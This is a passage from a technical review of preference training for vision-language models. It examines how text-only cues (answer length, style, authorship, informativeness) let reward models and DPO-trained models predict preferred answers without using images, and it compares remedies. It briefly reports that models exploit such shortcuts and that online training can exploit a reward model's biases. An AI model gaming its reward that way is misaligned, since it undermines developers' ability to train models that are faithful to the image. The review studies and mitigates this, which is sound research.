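Training language and vision in separate stages may also weaken the use of images. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) compared joint training on text, image understanding and image generation with training on them in separate stages, in all six possible orders, using a trillion tokens each time. Joint training did better on visual tasks than all six orders. These included orders that began with images, so the problem cannot be only that language came first.

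Another proposed cause is information imbalance, meaning that a text usually describes only a small part of what an image contains. *Two Effects, One Trigger* (2024) tested this in contrastive models, which learn to match images with captions. When the captions included more of the image's attributes, the models became less biased towards objects. *Modality Competition* (2022) explains theoretically why networks trained jointly on several kinds of input can do worse than the best network trained on one. It studies late fusion, where the network processes each kind of input separately before combining them, whereas a LLaVA model puts image and text tokens into one sequence. Applying either result to DPO is an extrapolation.

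The vision encoder could also be at fault. If developers freeze it during preference training, DPO cannot teach it to extract new details. DPO can still change how the language model uses the details the encoder already provides, which are often sufficient. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) examined wrong answers about the colour, material or shape of objects in more than 6,000 images. They trained a probe to check whether the image tokens inside the language model contained evidence for the right answer. They estimate that this evidence was present for 84.4% of a LLaVA model's errors and 70.0% of a Qwen model's. Their lower bounds, 77.5% and 61.0%, depend on an assumption about the probe's reliability. When they increased attention to the relevant object, the models corrected errors with detectable evidence twice as often as errors without it. The study examined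 finished models, so it does not show whether preference training caused them to leave this evidence unused.

Chen and Li froze the encoder of a LLaVA-NeXT model during instruction tuning, not DPO. This lowered the model's general performance but had almost no effect on how its text-only gains developed. They suspect that the encoder's design matters more than whether it is frozen, and that Qwen2.5-VL relies less on text because its encoder is stronger. But Qwen2.5-VL also has a different language model and training data, so the comparison cannot isolate the encoder's effect.

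## Can the preferred answer be predicted from the text alone?

A text cue can weaken the signal from the image only if it predicts the preference labels well. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) measured how well text alone predicts these labels in three public datasets. They built their reward models from InternVL2-8B, an 8-billion-parameter VLM, by replacing the next-token prediction layer with one that outputs a single score and training the model to score the preferred answer higher. The loss has the same form as the DPO loss, with this explicit score in place of the implicit reward.

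The three datasets were built differently. VLFeedback, the source of the Silkie pairs in the Bunny experiment, has about 79,000 training questions, each with four answers rated by GPT-4V. POVID has about 16,000 standard answers, each paired with a copy in which the developers inserted hallucinations. RLHF-V has about 5,000 model answers that people corrected. The table shows how often each reward model scored the preferred answer higher on test pairs from the dataset it was trained on.

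| Images in training | Images in testing | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Yes | Yes | 87.1% | 100.0% | 87.0% |
| No | No | 85.4% | 99.5% | 85.5% |
| No | Yes | 86.2% | 99.8% | 84.0% |
| Yes | No | 82.5% | 98.8% | 84.3% |

Removing the images altogether lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on average. On RLHF-V, the difference was six of the 400 test pairs. The models trained with images also kept most of their accuracy when they were tested without them, so most of what they had learned was available in the text. Their largest drop was 4.6 points, on VLFeedback, and part of it may only reflect that they had not been trained on inputs with missing images.

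The labels can be correct even when the preferred answer can be predicted from the text alone. An annotator may prefer an answer because it matches the photograph, and that answer may also happen to have wording that identifies it as the preferred one.

### From accuracy to loss

Suppose a text-only predictor ranks 85.5% of the pairs correctly and has the same confidence, 85.5%, in each of its rankings. Its average loss is

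$$-0.855\log 0.855-0.145\log 0.145\approx 0.414$$

compared with 0.693 for guessing. A predictor with the same accuracy could do better still if it were more confident on some pairs than on others and its confidence matched how often it was right. The same calculation for the 87.0% accuracy with images gives 0.386. By this rough measure, text alone achieves about nine tenths of the reduction in loss that text and image achieve together.

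When a text cue is right in a share *p* of pairs, learning it lowers the average weight from 0.5 to $2p(1-p)$. At 85.5% accuracy this is 0.25, so half of the original training signal remains. At POVID's 99.5% it is 0.01, and the loss is about 0.03. If a model learned the text cue first, POVID would provide very little further signal for using the images, while RLHF-V and VLFeedback would still provide a substantial amount.

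Because the experiment used reward models, these figures show what can be learned from the data, not what a DPO-trained model learned. A DPO-trained model could in principle learn the same thing as the reward models. If a reward $r_t(q,y)$ depends only on the question and the answer, then by Rafailov and colleagues' formula, the best model for that reward has a margin of $r_t(q,y_w)-r_t(q,y_l)$ for every image. That is an unconditional preference, although the model's answers would still depend on the image through the reference model.

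DPO may not learn this solution. A reward model scores an answer after processing all of it, whereas a DPO-trained model's score is built from changes in the probability of each token, given only the tokens before it. A cue that is obvious by the end of an answer may be harder to use that way. One could test this by computing a DPO-trained model's margins on these datasets with and without the image, much as Ko and colleagues did with captions.

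### Reward models on unfamiliar data

Li and colleagues also tested each reward model on the two datasets it had not trained on, this time with images throughout.

| Trained on | Tested on VLFeedback | Tested on POVID | Tested on RLHF-V |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| VLFeedback | 87.1% | 89.5% | 69.0% |
| POVID | 60.0% | 100.0% | 47.8% |
| RLHF-V | 67.5% | 75.0% | 87.0% |

Average accuracy fell from 91.4% on the dataset each model was trained on to 68.1% on the other two. The model trained on POVID had perfect accuracy on POVID but did slightly worse than chance on RLHF-V. If these models had learned to check answers against images, the skill should have carried over better, since all three datasets are meant to favour answers that are faithful to the image. The amount of data does not explain the difference. A model trained on 3,000 VLFeedback questions averaged 78.8% on the other two datasets,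 compared with 79.3% for a model trained on the full set.

Accuracy can fall on new data for many reasons, including different kinds of questions and different annotator standards. To isolate the role of text, Li and colleagues introduced a measure called Shortcut-Failure Degradation. They train a text-only reward model on the same data as the full model, then use it to split an unfamiliar test set into pairs it ranks correctly and pairs it ranks incorrectly. The measure is the full model's accuracy on the first group minus its accuracy on the second.

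Suppose the text-only model ranks 240 of 400 pairs correctly. If the full model is right on 216 of those and on 80 of the other 160, its accuracy is 90% on the first group and 50% on the second, so the degradation is 40 points. If the two models' mistakes were unrelated, the degradation would be about zero. Across the six transfers, it ranged from 14.2 to 57.5 points and averaged 39.5.

The full models tend to fail where text-only models fail, even though they have the images. This is good evidence that they rely on similar cues, but the size of the effect is hard to interpret because some pairs are ambiguous or mislabeled, and both kinds of model will tend to get those wrong for reasons unrelated to any text cue. Splitting the test set by whether a second model trained with images gets each pair right would show how much two similar models' mistakes overlap anyway.

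Li and colleagues suspected that visual details are harder to learn than wording, so they cut each image into more pieces to give the model finer detail. Accuracy on unfamiliar datasets mostly improved, but only slightly. Going from six pieces to twelve barely reduced the degradation.

### Length, irrelevant detail and informativeness

Length is the most obvious text-only cue. The preferred answer is the longer one in 67.8% of RLHF-V's training pairs, 59.8% of VLFeedback's and 31.5% of POVID's. Always choosing the longer answer would reduce the loss on RLHF-V to about 0.63. That reduction is less than a quarter of the one implied by the text-only model's accuracy. When Li and colleagues balanced the lengths in the test sets, the text-only models' accuracy dropped only slightly.

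The transfer results also suggest that length is not the main cue. The model trained on RLHF-V scored 75.0% on POVID. If it had learned to choose the longer answer, it would have scored about 32%, because the preferred answer in POVID is usually shorter.

POVID contains a subtler cue. Its developers made rejected answers by adding hallucinations to correct ones, and the additions often include descriptive detail that the question did not ask for. A model can learn that irrelevant detail marks the rejected answer, without learning whether the detail is true. In one example, Li and colleagues slightly altered both answers of such a pair, and neither the text-only nor the full reward model then scored the correct answer higher. A single case shows only that such a cue can exist, but the 99.5% accuracy without images suggests that cues of some kind run through nearly all of POVID. Zhang, Zhao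 and colleagues (2026), in *DT2IT-MRM*, likewise attribute the poor generalization of datasets with inserted errors to reward models learning the patterns that distinguish edited from original answers. (Who or what wrote each answer can be a cue as well.)

Cues can also come from the labels, because a judge that makes little use of the image will label pairs mainly by their text. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) tested six VLM judges on pairs of answers that people had already compared. On VL-RewardBench, a benchmark for judges, GPT-4o agreed with the human choice 61.1% of the time with the image and 57.9% without it. On MLLM-as-a-Judge, another benchmark, the figures were 66.5% and 65.5%. The image raised no judge's agreement by as much as five points on either benchmark, and two judges did slightly better without it on MLLM-as-a-Judge.

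Zou and colleagues trace this to a preference for informative answers, meaning those that add explanations, facts or examples to a minimal reply. In one case, the question was what a park was called. One answer correctly said that the picture did not show the name, and the other gave a name and claimed it was inscribed on a bench. The judge chose the second answer, although the same model, when asked the question directly, recognized that the name was not visible.

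GPT-4o's accuracy on MLLM-as-a-Judge was 59.0 points higher when the answer people preferred was also the more informative one. Equalizing the answers' lengths reduced this gap to 44.6 points, so length explains only part of it. But GPT-4o also decided which answers counted as more informative, so its result is partly a comparison with its own judgments. Gemini-2.5-Flash had a smaller gap, 40.6 points before the lengths were equalized and 33.7 after.

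The study did not test GPT-4V or examine VLFeedback's labels, so it offers only a possible explanation for some of the 85.4% text-only accuracy on VLFeedback. It also cannot explain the equally high text-only accuracy on RLHF-V, where people made the corrections. The remedy depends on where the accuracy comes from. Rewriting the answers can remove a cue that comes from how developers wrote them. But if the judge did not use the image, the labels carry little visual information, and no training objective can recover what is missing.

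### Giving more weight to pairs that text cannot decide

Li and colleagues' own remedy leaves the data unchanged. They train two reward models side by side, one with images and one without, and multiply the full model's loss on each pair by

$$w=\frac{\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{text}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{text}}+\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{full}}}$$

If the text-only model has a loss of 0.1 on a pair and the full model has a loss of 0.4, the weight is 0.2. If the text-only loss is 1.6 instead, the weight is 0.8. The full model therefore learns more from pairs on which the text-only model does badly. If both models have equally high losses on a pair, perhaps because its label is wrong, the weight is 0.5. Developers can discard the text-only model after training, so running the full model takes no extra computation.

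Average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on familiar ones fell from 91.4% to 90.2%. This small loss would be expected if the model had stopped using a cue that works only on the familiar datasets. Smaller versions, with 2 and 4 billion parameters, gained 6.4 and 6.8 points on unfamiliar datasets. Shortcut-Failure Degradation fell in all six transfers, but the accuracy gain is more independent evidence, because the method trains against a text-only model of the same kind as the one that defines Shortcut-Failure Degradation.

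The reweighted models were also better at choosing answers. Li and colleagues sampled 64 answers from InternVL2-8B to each question in three benchmarks and kept the one with the highest reward. Without selection, InternVL2-8B scored 43.4 on MM-Vet, a general test of visual abilities. Selecting with the standard reward model trained on RLHF-V lowered the score to 39.9, while selecting with the reweighted model raised it to 44.5. The reweighted models did better than the standard ones on all three benchmarks, whichever dataset they were trained on.

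The text-only baseline is part of this method. Reweighting still works only if the text cue fails on some pairs. If the text-only model were as accurate on POVID's training pairs as on its test pairs, it would fail on only about 80 of the 16,000. Li and colleagues also applied the method only to reward models, though a DPO version could weight the pairs in the same way while a second copy of the VLM trains on them without images.

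### Matching style and length in VaPR

Another approach is to remove the cues from the answers. Wadhawan, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2025), in *VAPR*, had GPT-4o make correct answers false with as few changes as possible. For example, it changed "four" to "six" in "There are four planes visible in the image". The resulting dataset, VaPR, has 30,000 pairs. On average, the two answers in a pair differ by a word-level edit distance of 6 and by 3 tokens in length. The averages are 30 and 16 for POVID, and 62 and 15 for RLAIF-V, a dataset in which open models supplied the feedback.

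Wadhawan and colleagues also trained models with DPO. On POVID, the share of pairs with a positive margin quickly reached 100%, while on VaPR it rose more gradually and did not saturate. They suspect that the POVID model was exploiting length and style. This is more plausible given the text-only reward model's 99.5% accuracy, which shows that such cues were available. Running DPO on POVID without images would test the suspicion directly.

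Models trained on VaPR generally performed better. On NaturalBench, which pairs questions with pairs of images so that a model cannot do well by ignoring the images, LLaVA-1.5-7B's score rose from 12.7 to 14.5 after training on VaPR, compared with 13.1 after training on POVID. The 13B version's score rose from 14.9 to 18.2, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's from 32.0 to 32.8. Fine-tuning on VaPR's correct answers alone lowered all three scores, so the gains came from contrasting the answers, not merely from the choice of examples. But the comparison with POVID used a POVID model that other researchers had trained on different questions and with different settings, so it cannot isolate the effect of matching style and length.

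Even when two answers are closely matched, the text can still hint at which one is preferred. In 79% of VaPR's pairs, the rejected answer is listed as the longer one, by an average of one token. This group may include ties, because the two published shares add up to 100%, with no separate share for ties. If it doesn't, always choosing the shorter answer would be right 79% of the time. An edited claim may also be less plausible than the original. And an editor may favour certain replacements, which is presumably one reason Wadhawan and colleagues kept lists of overused ones and told GPT-4o to avoid them.

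*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* illustrates how much a small imbalance in length can matter. Its reward models were trained to prefer a real caption to a copy with a small change, such as a different colour. Two thirds of the pairs matched exactly in length, and in the rest the altered caption was about 5% shorter. On a benchmark category that is sensitive to length, a 2B model scored 99.8% and an 8B model 18.7%, because the scores they assigned had become correlated with length in opposite directions. Taking the rejected captions from other images was worse. The model reached 99% accuracy in training, but on a general benchmark it scored lower than the backbone had before any reward training. The paper attributes this to length and style.

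A text-only reward model trained on VaPR would show how much of the cue remains, but the main experiments do not include one. Accuracy close to 50% would mean the matching had succeeded, while 80% would mean that a model could still identify the preferred answer from the text alone in most pairs, despite the dataset's small edits.

### NaPO and answers written without the image

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Multimodal Large Language Models via Noise-Aware Preference Optimization*, target the language prior more directly. They add two more rejected answers to each pair in RLAIF-V, using LLaVA-1.5-7B to generate one with the image masked and the other with the question masked. If the image shows a polar bear and the question is whether the bear is white, the model may answer that it is brown when the image is masked. Rejecting that answer penalizes reliance on the language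 prior.

The difficulty is that the prior is often right. If the photograph does show a brown bear, the same procedure marks a correct answer as rejected. To limit the damage from such pairs, Zhang and colleagues use a modified loss for the added answers, called NaPO. For a margin *M* it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NaPO}}=\frac{1-\sigma(M)^q}{q}$$

with *q* between 0 and 1. As *q* approaches 0, this becomes the DPO loss. Differentiating it shows that each pair's weight is $\sigma(M)^q\,\sigma(-M)$, where DPO has just $\sigma(-M)$. A pair that the model ranks wrongly, with a margin of −3, has a weight of 0.95 under DPO and 0.21 under NaPO with *q* = 0.5. The method sets *q* higher when the average margin in a batch is smaller, so it is more cautious where the model disagrees with the labels.

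This is nearly the opposite of Li and colleagues' approach. If a model has learned a text cue, the pairs it ranks wrongly will include those where the cue fails. These pairs could teach it to use the image, but NaPO treats them as probable noise. A text-only model could help to distinguish them from mislabelled pairs, because a pair that the text-only model ranks wrongly but the full model ranks correctly is unlikely to be mislabelled.

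LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 25.4 on VLind-Bench after standard DPO on RLAIF-V and 44.0 with the extra answers and the new loss. VLind-Bench tests reliance on language priors, and higher scores are better. The share of Object HalBench descriptions with a hallucinated object fell from 32.0% to 25.7%. Standard DPO on the enlarged dataset gave 32.2 on VLind-Bench and 29.0% on Object HalBench, so both the data and the loss seem to have helped. But the original model scored zero on VLind-Bench, which suggests that the score also depends on something else, such as whether the model gives every question the same answer. The 13B model's VLind-Bench score improved much less, from 21.2 to 25.1.

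These results concern the trained model, and the main experiments don't include a text-only training run, which would show whether learning the new pairs requires the image. At least half of the added rejected answers look easy to recognize from the text. An answer written without seeing the question will often be off-topic, for example describing the view when the question asks about the bear's colour. A model can learn to reject it by comparing it with the question. Answers written without the image should be harder to spot, since they do respond to the question.

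### Easy pairs in DA-DPO

Qiu and colleagues observed that models trained with DPO overfit to pairs that are easy to tell apart. Their method, DA-DPO, uses CLIP and a LLaVA model to score how easy each pair is, then converts the result into a factor *b* between 1 and 2 that multiplies the margin inside the loss. Easier pairs get a larger factor.

This method gives easy pairs more weight than hard ones at small margins and less at large margins, so the usual description of it as down-weighting easy pairs is only partly accurate. A pair's gradient is proportional to $b\,\sigma(-bM)$. At a margin of zero, this is 1.0 for the easiest pairs and 0.5 for the hardest. The order reverses at a margin of about 0.9, and at a margin of 2 the values are 0.04 for the easiest and 0.12 for the hardest. Easy pairs therefore stop contributing sooner, and hard pairs account for more of the later training.

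With LLaVA-1.5-7B, 28.0% of AMBER responses contained a hallucination after DA-DPO, compared with 35.7% after standard DPO, while coverage was similar (57.4% against 58.4%). DA-DPO also did much less damage to other abilities. Standard DPO reduced the model's score on GQA, a test of visual reasoning, from 62.0 to 45.3, while DA-DPO reduced it only to 59.8. Deleting the easiest 10%, 25% or 50% of the pairs was less effective, with GQA scores of only 53 to 56 and scores on SEED-Bench, another general test, below those of standard DPO.

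None of this shows that the model relies less on text cues, because both measures of difficulty use the image. A pair that CLIP rates as easy may be useful for teaching the model to use the image, while CLIP could rate a pair that differs only in style as hard, which would let that pair keep its influence for longer. The LLaVA score adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, so it tends to favour shorter answers and partly measures length.

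Qiu and colleagues' main experiments also lack a text-only baseline. Their method could measure difficulty with a text-only reward model instead of CLIP and LLaVA, with no other change. Pairs would then count as easy only when the preferred answer could be predicted from their wording.

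## Does it matter who wrote the answers being compared?

If GPT-4V writes the preferred answer in every pair and the model being trained writes the rejected one, the answers will differ in vocabulary, sentence structure and length. Even if GPT-4V's answers are better because they match the photographs, the model can lower the DPO loss by learning to imitate GPT-4V's style without using the photographs.

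Answers are on-policy if the model being trained generated them, and off-policy if people or other models wrote them. This is separate from the distinction between offline training, which uses pairs collected beforehand, and online training, which samples new answers as the model changes. An offline dataset can consist entirely of the model's own answers.

### Authorship as a text-only cue

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, compared two ways of building preference pairs for text-only models. In one, GPT-4o wrote the preferred answer and the model in training wrote the rejected one. In the other, the model wrote several answers and a reward model picked the best and the worst. The DPO loss fell almost to zero within the first few training steps with GPT-4o's answers, but stayed fairly high and fell slowly when the model wrote both. A linear classifier also separated GPT-4o's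 answers from the rejected ones by a wide margin. GPT-4o's answers may have been better, so the classifier could have picked up quality as well as style. In a VLM, a loss near zero would leave almost no gradient for learning from the image, whether style or quality caused it.

There is some evidence of the same cue in VLM data. The unedited answer is the preferred one in POVID and the rejected one in RLHF-V, so a reward model that had learned to recognize unedited answers would do well on one dataset and worse than chance on the other. *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs*, a 2024 study from Apple, reports this pattern and suggests the same explanation. A LLaVA-1.5-7B reward model trained on POVID ranked 99% of held-out POVID pairs correctly but only 24% of RLHF-V pairs. One trained on RLHF-V scored 86% on RLHF-V and 12% on POVID.

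Not every model seems to learn this rule. Li and colleagues' reward models did about as well as chance on the first of these transfers and much better on the second. In the Apple study, a reward model based on the newer LLaVA-1.6-7B scored 34% on RLHF-V after training on POVID, which is also closer to chance.

### When the preferred answer is very unlikely

DPO may also fail to make the model produce off-policy answers. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, start from the KL penalty in the objective behind DPO. For each answer *y*, the divergence contains the term

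$$\pi_\theta(y\mid m,q)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid m,q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid m,q)}$$

If the reference model's probability for an answer approaches zero while the trained model's does not, this term grows without limit. They conclude that a model can never learn such an answer through DPO.

A language model gives every sequence of tokens some probability, so "never" is too strong. Suppose the reference model gives an answer a log-probability of −150. A model that produced this answer half the time would diverge from the reference model by about 74, and with β at 0.1 the penalty would be about 7.4. That is large compared with a margin of 2, but a big enough reward could outweigh it.

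Yang and colleagues' argument about the gradient is more convincing. A pair's weight shrinks as its margin grows, so if the preferred answer starts out extremely unlikely, the weight can become tiny before the model would ever generate that answer. Suppose the rejected answer has a log-probability of −50 and the preferred one −150. A margin of 2 closes only 20 units of this 100-unit gap. The weight is then less than a quarter of its initial value, but the rejected answer is still about $e^{80}$ times as likely as the preferred one. Closing the whole gap would take a margin of 10, where the weight is about 0.00005.

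This problem could make the authorship cue easier to learn. A token with a probability of 0.9 can gain at most 0.1 in log-probability, while one with a probability of 0.001 can gain 6.9. Three such low-probability tokens could supply a margin of 2 by themselves. If they come from a stronger model's stock phrases, the loss can fall a long way while the trained model learns little more than those phrases. This is a conjecture, but it fits the sudden drop in the loss with GPT-4o's answers.

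Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) go further in *P²-DPO*, arguing that the implicit reward of a strictly off-policy answer becomes infinite, which would eliminate the gradient. But the trained model starts as a copy of the reference model, so every answer starts with an implicit reward of zero, however unlikely it is.

They also measured how well RLHF-V's pairs fit LLaVA-1.5, using a score that is negative when the base model disfavours the preferred answer. It averaged −58.5 and was negative for 68.3% of pairs. A magnitude that large suggests the score sums token log-probabilities, which penalizes long answers. Since RLHF-V's preferred answers are usually the longer ones, the score may partly measure length.

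### Fine-tuning on corrections before DPO

Yang and colleagues' remedy, OPA-DPO (On-Policy Alignment DPO), changes the reference model so that the corrected answers are no longer unlikely. They used 4,800 examples from RLAIF-V and proceeded in four steps:

1. LLaVA-1.5 generates an answer to each question.
2. GPT-4V checks the answer against the image, sentence by sentence, and corrects errors with as few changes as possible.
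3. LLaVA-1.5 trains for two epochs on the corrected answers and on the preferred answers already in the dataset.
4. The fine-tuned model becomes the reference model for four epochs of DPO, in which both kinds of preferred answer compete with LLaVA's original answer.

The DPO step also includes a comparison between images and a reward anchor. The table shows the results for the 7B model.

| Training | AMBER responses with a hallucination | AMBER coverage | Object HalBench descriptions with a hallucinated object |
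|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 34.7% | 51.6% | 55.7% |
| DPO only | 22.6% | 48.0% | 23.0% |
| Fine-tuning only | 23.2% | 52.8% | 28.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 11.6% | 47.9% | 13.0% |

Fine-tuning before DPO halved the AMBER hallucination rate compared with DPO alone. Coverage was almost the same, so naming fewer real objects cannot explain the improvement. The MMHal-Bench score rose from 2.01 before training to 2.83, but a model trained on 16,000 RLAIF-V pairs scored 3.00.

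It is less clear that the improvement came from making the data on-policy. The model that skipped the fine-tuning step also missed two epochs of supervised training on corrected answers, and that training reduced hallucination by itself. DPO lowered the AMBER rate by 12.1 points when it started from the original 7B model and by 11.6 when it started from the fine-tuned one. The second reduction is larger relative to its starting rate, but fine-tuning did not make DPO more effective in absolute terms. The 13B results support the on-policy explanation better, since DPO lowered the rate by 4.3 points from the original model and by 8.6 from the fine-tuned one.

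Yang and colleagues also measured how far each stage moved the 7B model, using 200 answers that GPT-4V had revised heavily. DPO alone produced an average KL divergence of 0.039 per token from the original model. They take this small shift as a sign that DPO could not bring the model close to the corrected answers. But DPO after fine-tuning moved the model even less, by 0.025, and still halved its AMBER hallucination rate, so a small divergence is weak evidence that DPO has failed to learn.

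More importantly for image use, OPA-DPO does not remove the authorship cue. Yang and colleagues call an answer on-policy if the reference model gives it more than some small probability, even if another model wrote it. GPT-4V's corrections meet this definition after fine-tuning, but GPT-4V still edited the preferred answer and LLaVA wrote the rejected one. Because the edits are small, they may leave only a faint trace of GPT-4V's style. Training a text-only reward model on these pairs would measure how much remains.

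Removing the image comparison from the DPO loss raised the 7B model's AMBER rate only from 11.6% to 15.4%, so most of the reduction did not depend on it. But without it, 15.7% of the AMBER responses got stuck in repetition, compared with 0.6% for the full method. Removing the anchor raised the AMBER rate less, to 13.2%.

The trained model was also more cautious. Yang and colleagues note that it answered "yes" less often on POPE, where its precision rose from 89.1% to 95.6% but its accuracy fell from 84.9% to 82.6%. Feng and colleagues later found that its recall on Object HalBench (the share of objects in the images that its descriptions mentioned) was 43.29%, compared with 54.50% for the preference method DAMA and 52.30% for their own PEA-DPO. DAMA also hallucinated in fewer descriptions than OPA-DPO (10.3% against 13.3%), so a low hallucination rate did not require such low recall. The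 ranking differed on AMBER, where OPA-DPO's coverage was slightly higher than PEA-DPO's (47.9% against 46.7%).

### Offline and online training compared

The Apple study trained LLaVA-1.6-7B in three ways: offline on two existing datasets, online on the model's own answers to the same questions, and on an equal mixture of both. The larger LLaVA-1.6-34B chose the better answer in each online pair. The MMHal-Bench scores below come from a version that also gives the judge the image. LLaVA-Bench measures general answer quality.

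| Questions from | Training | POPE | MMHal-Bench | LLaVA-Bench | Object recall |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| – | None | 86.4 | 2.71 | 79.0 | 68.1 |
| POVID | Offline | 88.1 | 3.07 | 78.6 | 73.5 |
| POVID | Online | 86.5 | 2.94 | 82.6 | 68.5 |
| POVID | Mixed | 88.0 | 3.10 | 82.8 | 74.5 |
| RLHF-V | Offline | 83.9 | 3.26 | 70.6 | 64.3 |
| RLHF-V | Online | 85.4 | 3.27 | 79.7 | 68.1 |
| RLHF-V | Mixed | 85.6 | 3.16 | 78.5 | 67.8 |

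Offline training did better on POPE and recall with POVID, while online training avoided most of the damage from RLHF-V. This may be because POVID's preferred answers come from LLaVA's instruction-tuning data, so the model already assigns them fairly high probability, whereas people and other models wrote RLHF-V's answers. A dataset with very strong text-only cues can still improve hallucination scores, as POVID did.

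The comparison changes the labels as well as who wrote the answers, and on-policy answers are of little use if the judge cannot tell which one is better. When LLaVA-1.6-7B judged its own POVID answers in place of the 34B model, it scored only 2.72 on MMHal-Bench, about the same as before training.

In a separate experiment, the Apple researchers varied which model wrote the preferred answer and had GPT-4 insert errors to make the rejected one. Preferred answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B worked slightly better than those from the stronger GPT-4V on POPE (87.5 against 86.8) and LLaVA-Bench (88.6 against 86.8), and equally well on MMHal-Bench. However, neither set of answers was strictly on-policy, because LLaVA-1.5 was not the model being trained.

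Experiments on newer models also favour a mixture. *Modality-Balancing Preference Optimization of Large Multimodal Models by Adversarial Negative Mining* (2025) compared training on an offline dataset, an online dataset and both together. The combination did best on 7 of 10 benchmarks with Qwen2-VL-7B and on 6 of 10 with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Some developers already use the model's own answers. According to the *Ovis2.5 Technical Report* (2025), each of that VLM's preference pairs comes from a group of answers sampled from its own pre-trained checkpoint, and DPO then updates the whole model, including the vision modules.

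Online training can also do worse than offline training. In *CroCo* (2026), a study of text-only models, offline DPO improved EuroLLM-9B's average score on Danish tasks by about 0.6, while online DPO changed it by at most 0.2. *CroCo* attributes this to the model continuing to find answers that exploit the reward model's biases during online training. If a VLM's judge rewards informative answers without checking the image, online training could likewise strengthen the VLM's preference for informative answers, whether or not they match the image.

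### Cues that remain when one model writes both answers

If a model samples two answers to the same question and image in the same way, knowing who wrote them does not help predict which one a judge will prefer. But the judge's choices can make other features predictive, such as the number of claims, even if every label is correct. Suppose each claim has a 10% chance of being false, and the judge prefers the answer with fewer false claims. An answer with three claims will beat one with eight in about 78% of the pairs that are not tied. The model can then reduce the loss by learning to make fewer claims, without learning which claims are false.

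This cue is still weaker than one that is almost always right. By the earlier formula, a cue that is right 78% of the time leaves an average weight of about 0.34, or two thirds of the initial training signal. On-policy sampling may therefore preserve more of the signal for learning from the image, but it doesn't guarantee that the model uses the image.

Sampling also limits which errors the model can learn to correct. Yang and colleagues point out that both answers may contain the same hallucination, in which case training on the pair doesn't teach the model to avoid it. One remedy is to sample more answers and choose among them more carefully, which *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) does with a classifier trained to detect hallucinations.

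*P²-DPO* instead makes the model's own answers differ by changing the image. In one kind of pair, the model writes the preferred answer with an enlarged view of the relevant region and the rejected answer with that region erased. In the other kind, it writes the rejected answer from a noisy image and the preferred answer using a decoding method that amplifies the difference between the clean and noisy images. The same model writes every answer, but the procedures differ. For example, the enlarged view comes with a specially designed prompt, which could affect the wording.

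On LLaVA-1.5-7B, this method lowered the share of AMBER responses with a hallucination from 36.4% to 26.7%, while standard DPO on RLHF-V's human corrections lowered it only to 34.5%. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the new method lowered the rate from 29.0% to 24.9%, while standard DPO raised it slightly, to 29.3%. But the new method changes the loss as well as who wrote the answers. It adds a term that compares the answer's probability under the enlarged and erased views, and removing that term in a LLaVA ablation raised the rate from 29.3% to 33.1%, close to the result for standard DPO. Changing who wrote the answers may therefore account for little of the improvement on this measure.

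Zhang and colleagues also come closer to measuring use of the image than Yang and colleagues or the Apple study, both of which relied on hallucination and general benchmarks. On questions about text in photographs, they compared the model's attention inside and outside the region containing the answer. The ratio was 14.7 before training, 15.6 after standard DPO and 18.7 after their method. Among questions where attention was already well focused, accuracy was 66.3% before training, 65.7% after standard DPO and 70.1% after their method. Attention alone does not show that the model used what was in the region, but the rise in accuracy makes it more plausible that the model used the image better.

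In their other test, which added noise to the images in POPE, the new model scored over 4 points higher than the original at a moderate noise level. This result is harder to interpret because the training rewards the model for giving the clean image's answer when it receives a noisy version of that image. The model could do this by recovering faint details or by guessing what such scenes usually contain. Replacing the image with one that reverses the correct answer would distinguish these possibilities.

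## Does comparing the same answer under two images help?

Matching the style of two answers, or having one model write both, weakens text-only cues but does not remove them. An image-contrastive pair instead keeps the question and answer fixed and uses two images, one that fits the answer and one that does not. Since the text is the same on both sides, a model cannot use the wording to tell them apart. *Modality-Fair Preference Optimization for Trustworthy MLLM Alignment* (2025) gives a reason to try this approach, reporting that VLMs tended to give the preferred answers even when the image was heavily distorted.

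### The image-contrastive loss

Wang and colleagues built this comparison into the modified objective that they tested on Bunny and LLaVA-1.5. They take the preferred answer *y<sub>w</sub>*, the original image *m<sub>w</sub>* and a second image *m<sub>l</sub>* made by cropping the original. The loss has the same form as DPO, but the two sides differ in the image instead of the answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{image}}=-\log\sigma\!\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid m_w,q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid m_w,q)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid m_l,q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid m_l,q)}\Big)$$

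The first term is the answer's implicit reward with the original image, and the second is its implicit reward with the cropped one. The text part of each reward depends only on the question and the answer, so it is the same in both terms and cancels.

Suppose training raises the log-probability of "no one is riding the motorcycle" by 20 regardless of the image. With β at 0.1, the implicit reward is 2 for both images, so the difference is 0 and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. The loss would be the same if the increase were 200 for both. To lower the loss, training has to change the answer's probability differently for the two images. If the log-probability rises by 20 with the original and stays the same with the crop, the loss falls to 0.127.

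Memorizing the text doesn't help either. Under ordinary DPO, a model can memorize which of two answers is the preferred one, but here there is only one answer to memorize. (A model might still succeed by noticing that the second image is damaged, and the two partition functions no longer cancel, but neither problem lets it succeed from the text alone.)

The full objective, mDPO, adds this loss and a reward anchor to the standard DPO loss.

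A model can satisfy both comparisons and still have an unconditional preference between the two answers. The table gives an example in units of implicit reward.

| Answer | Original image | Second image |
|---|---:|---:|
| "No one" (preferred) | 1 | −1 |
| "A woman" (rejected) | −1 | −3 |
| Margin between the answers | 2 | 2 |

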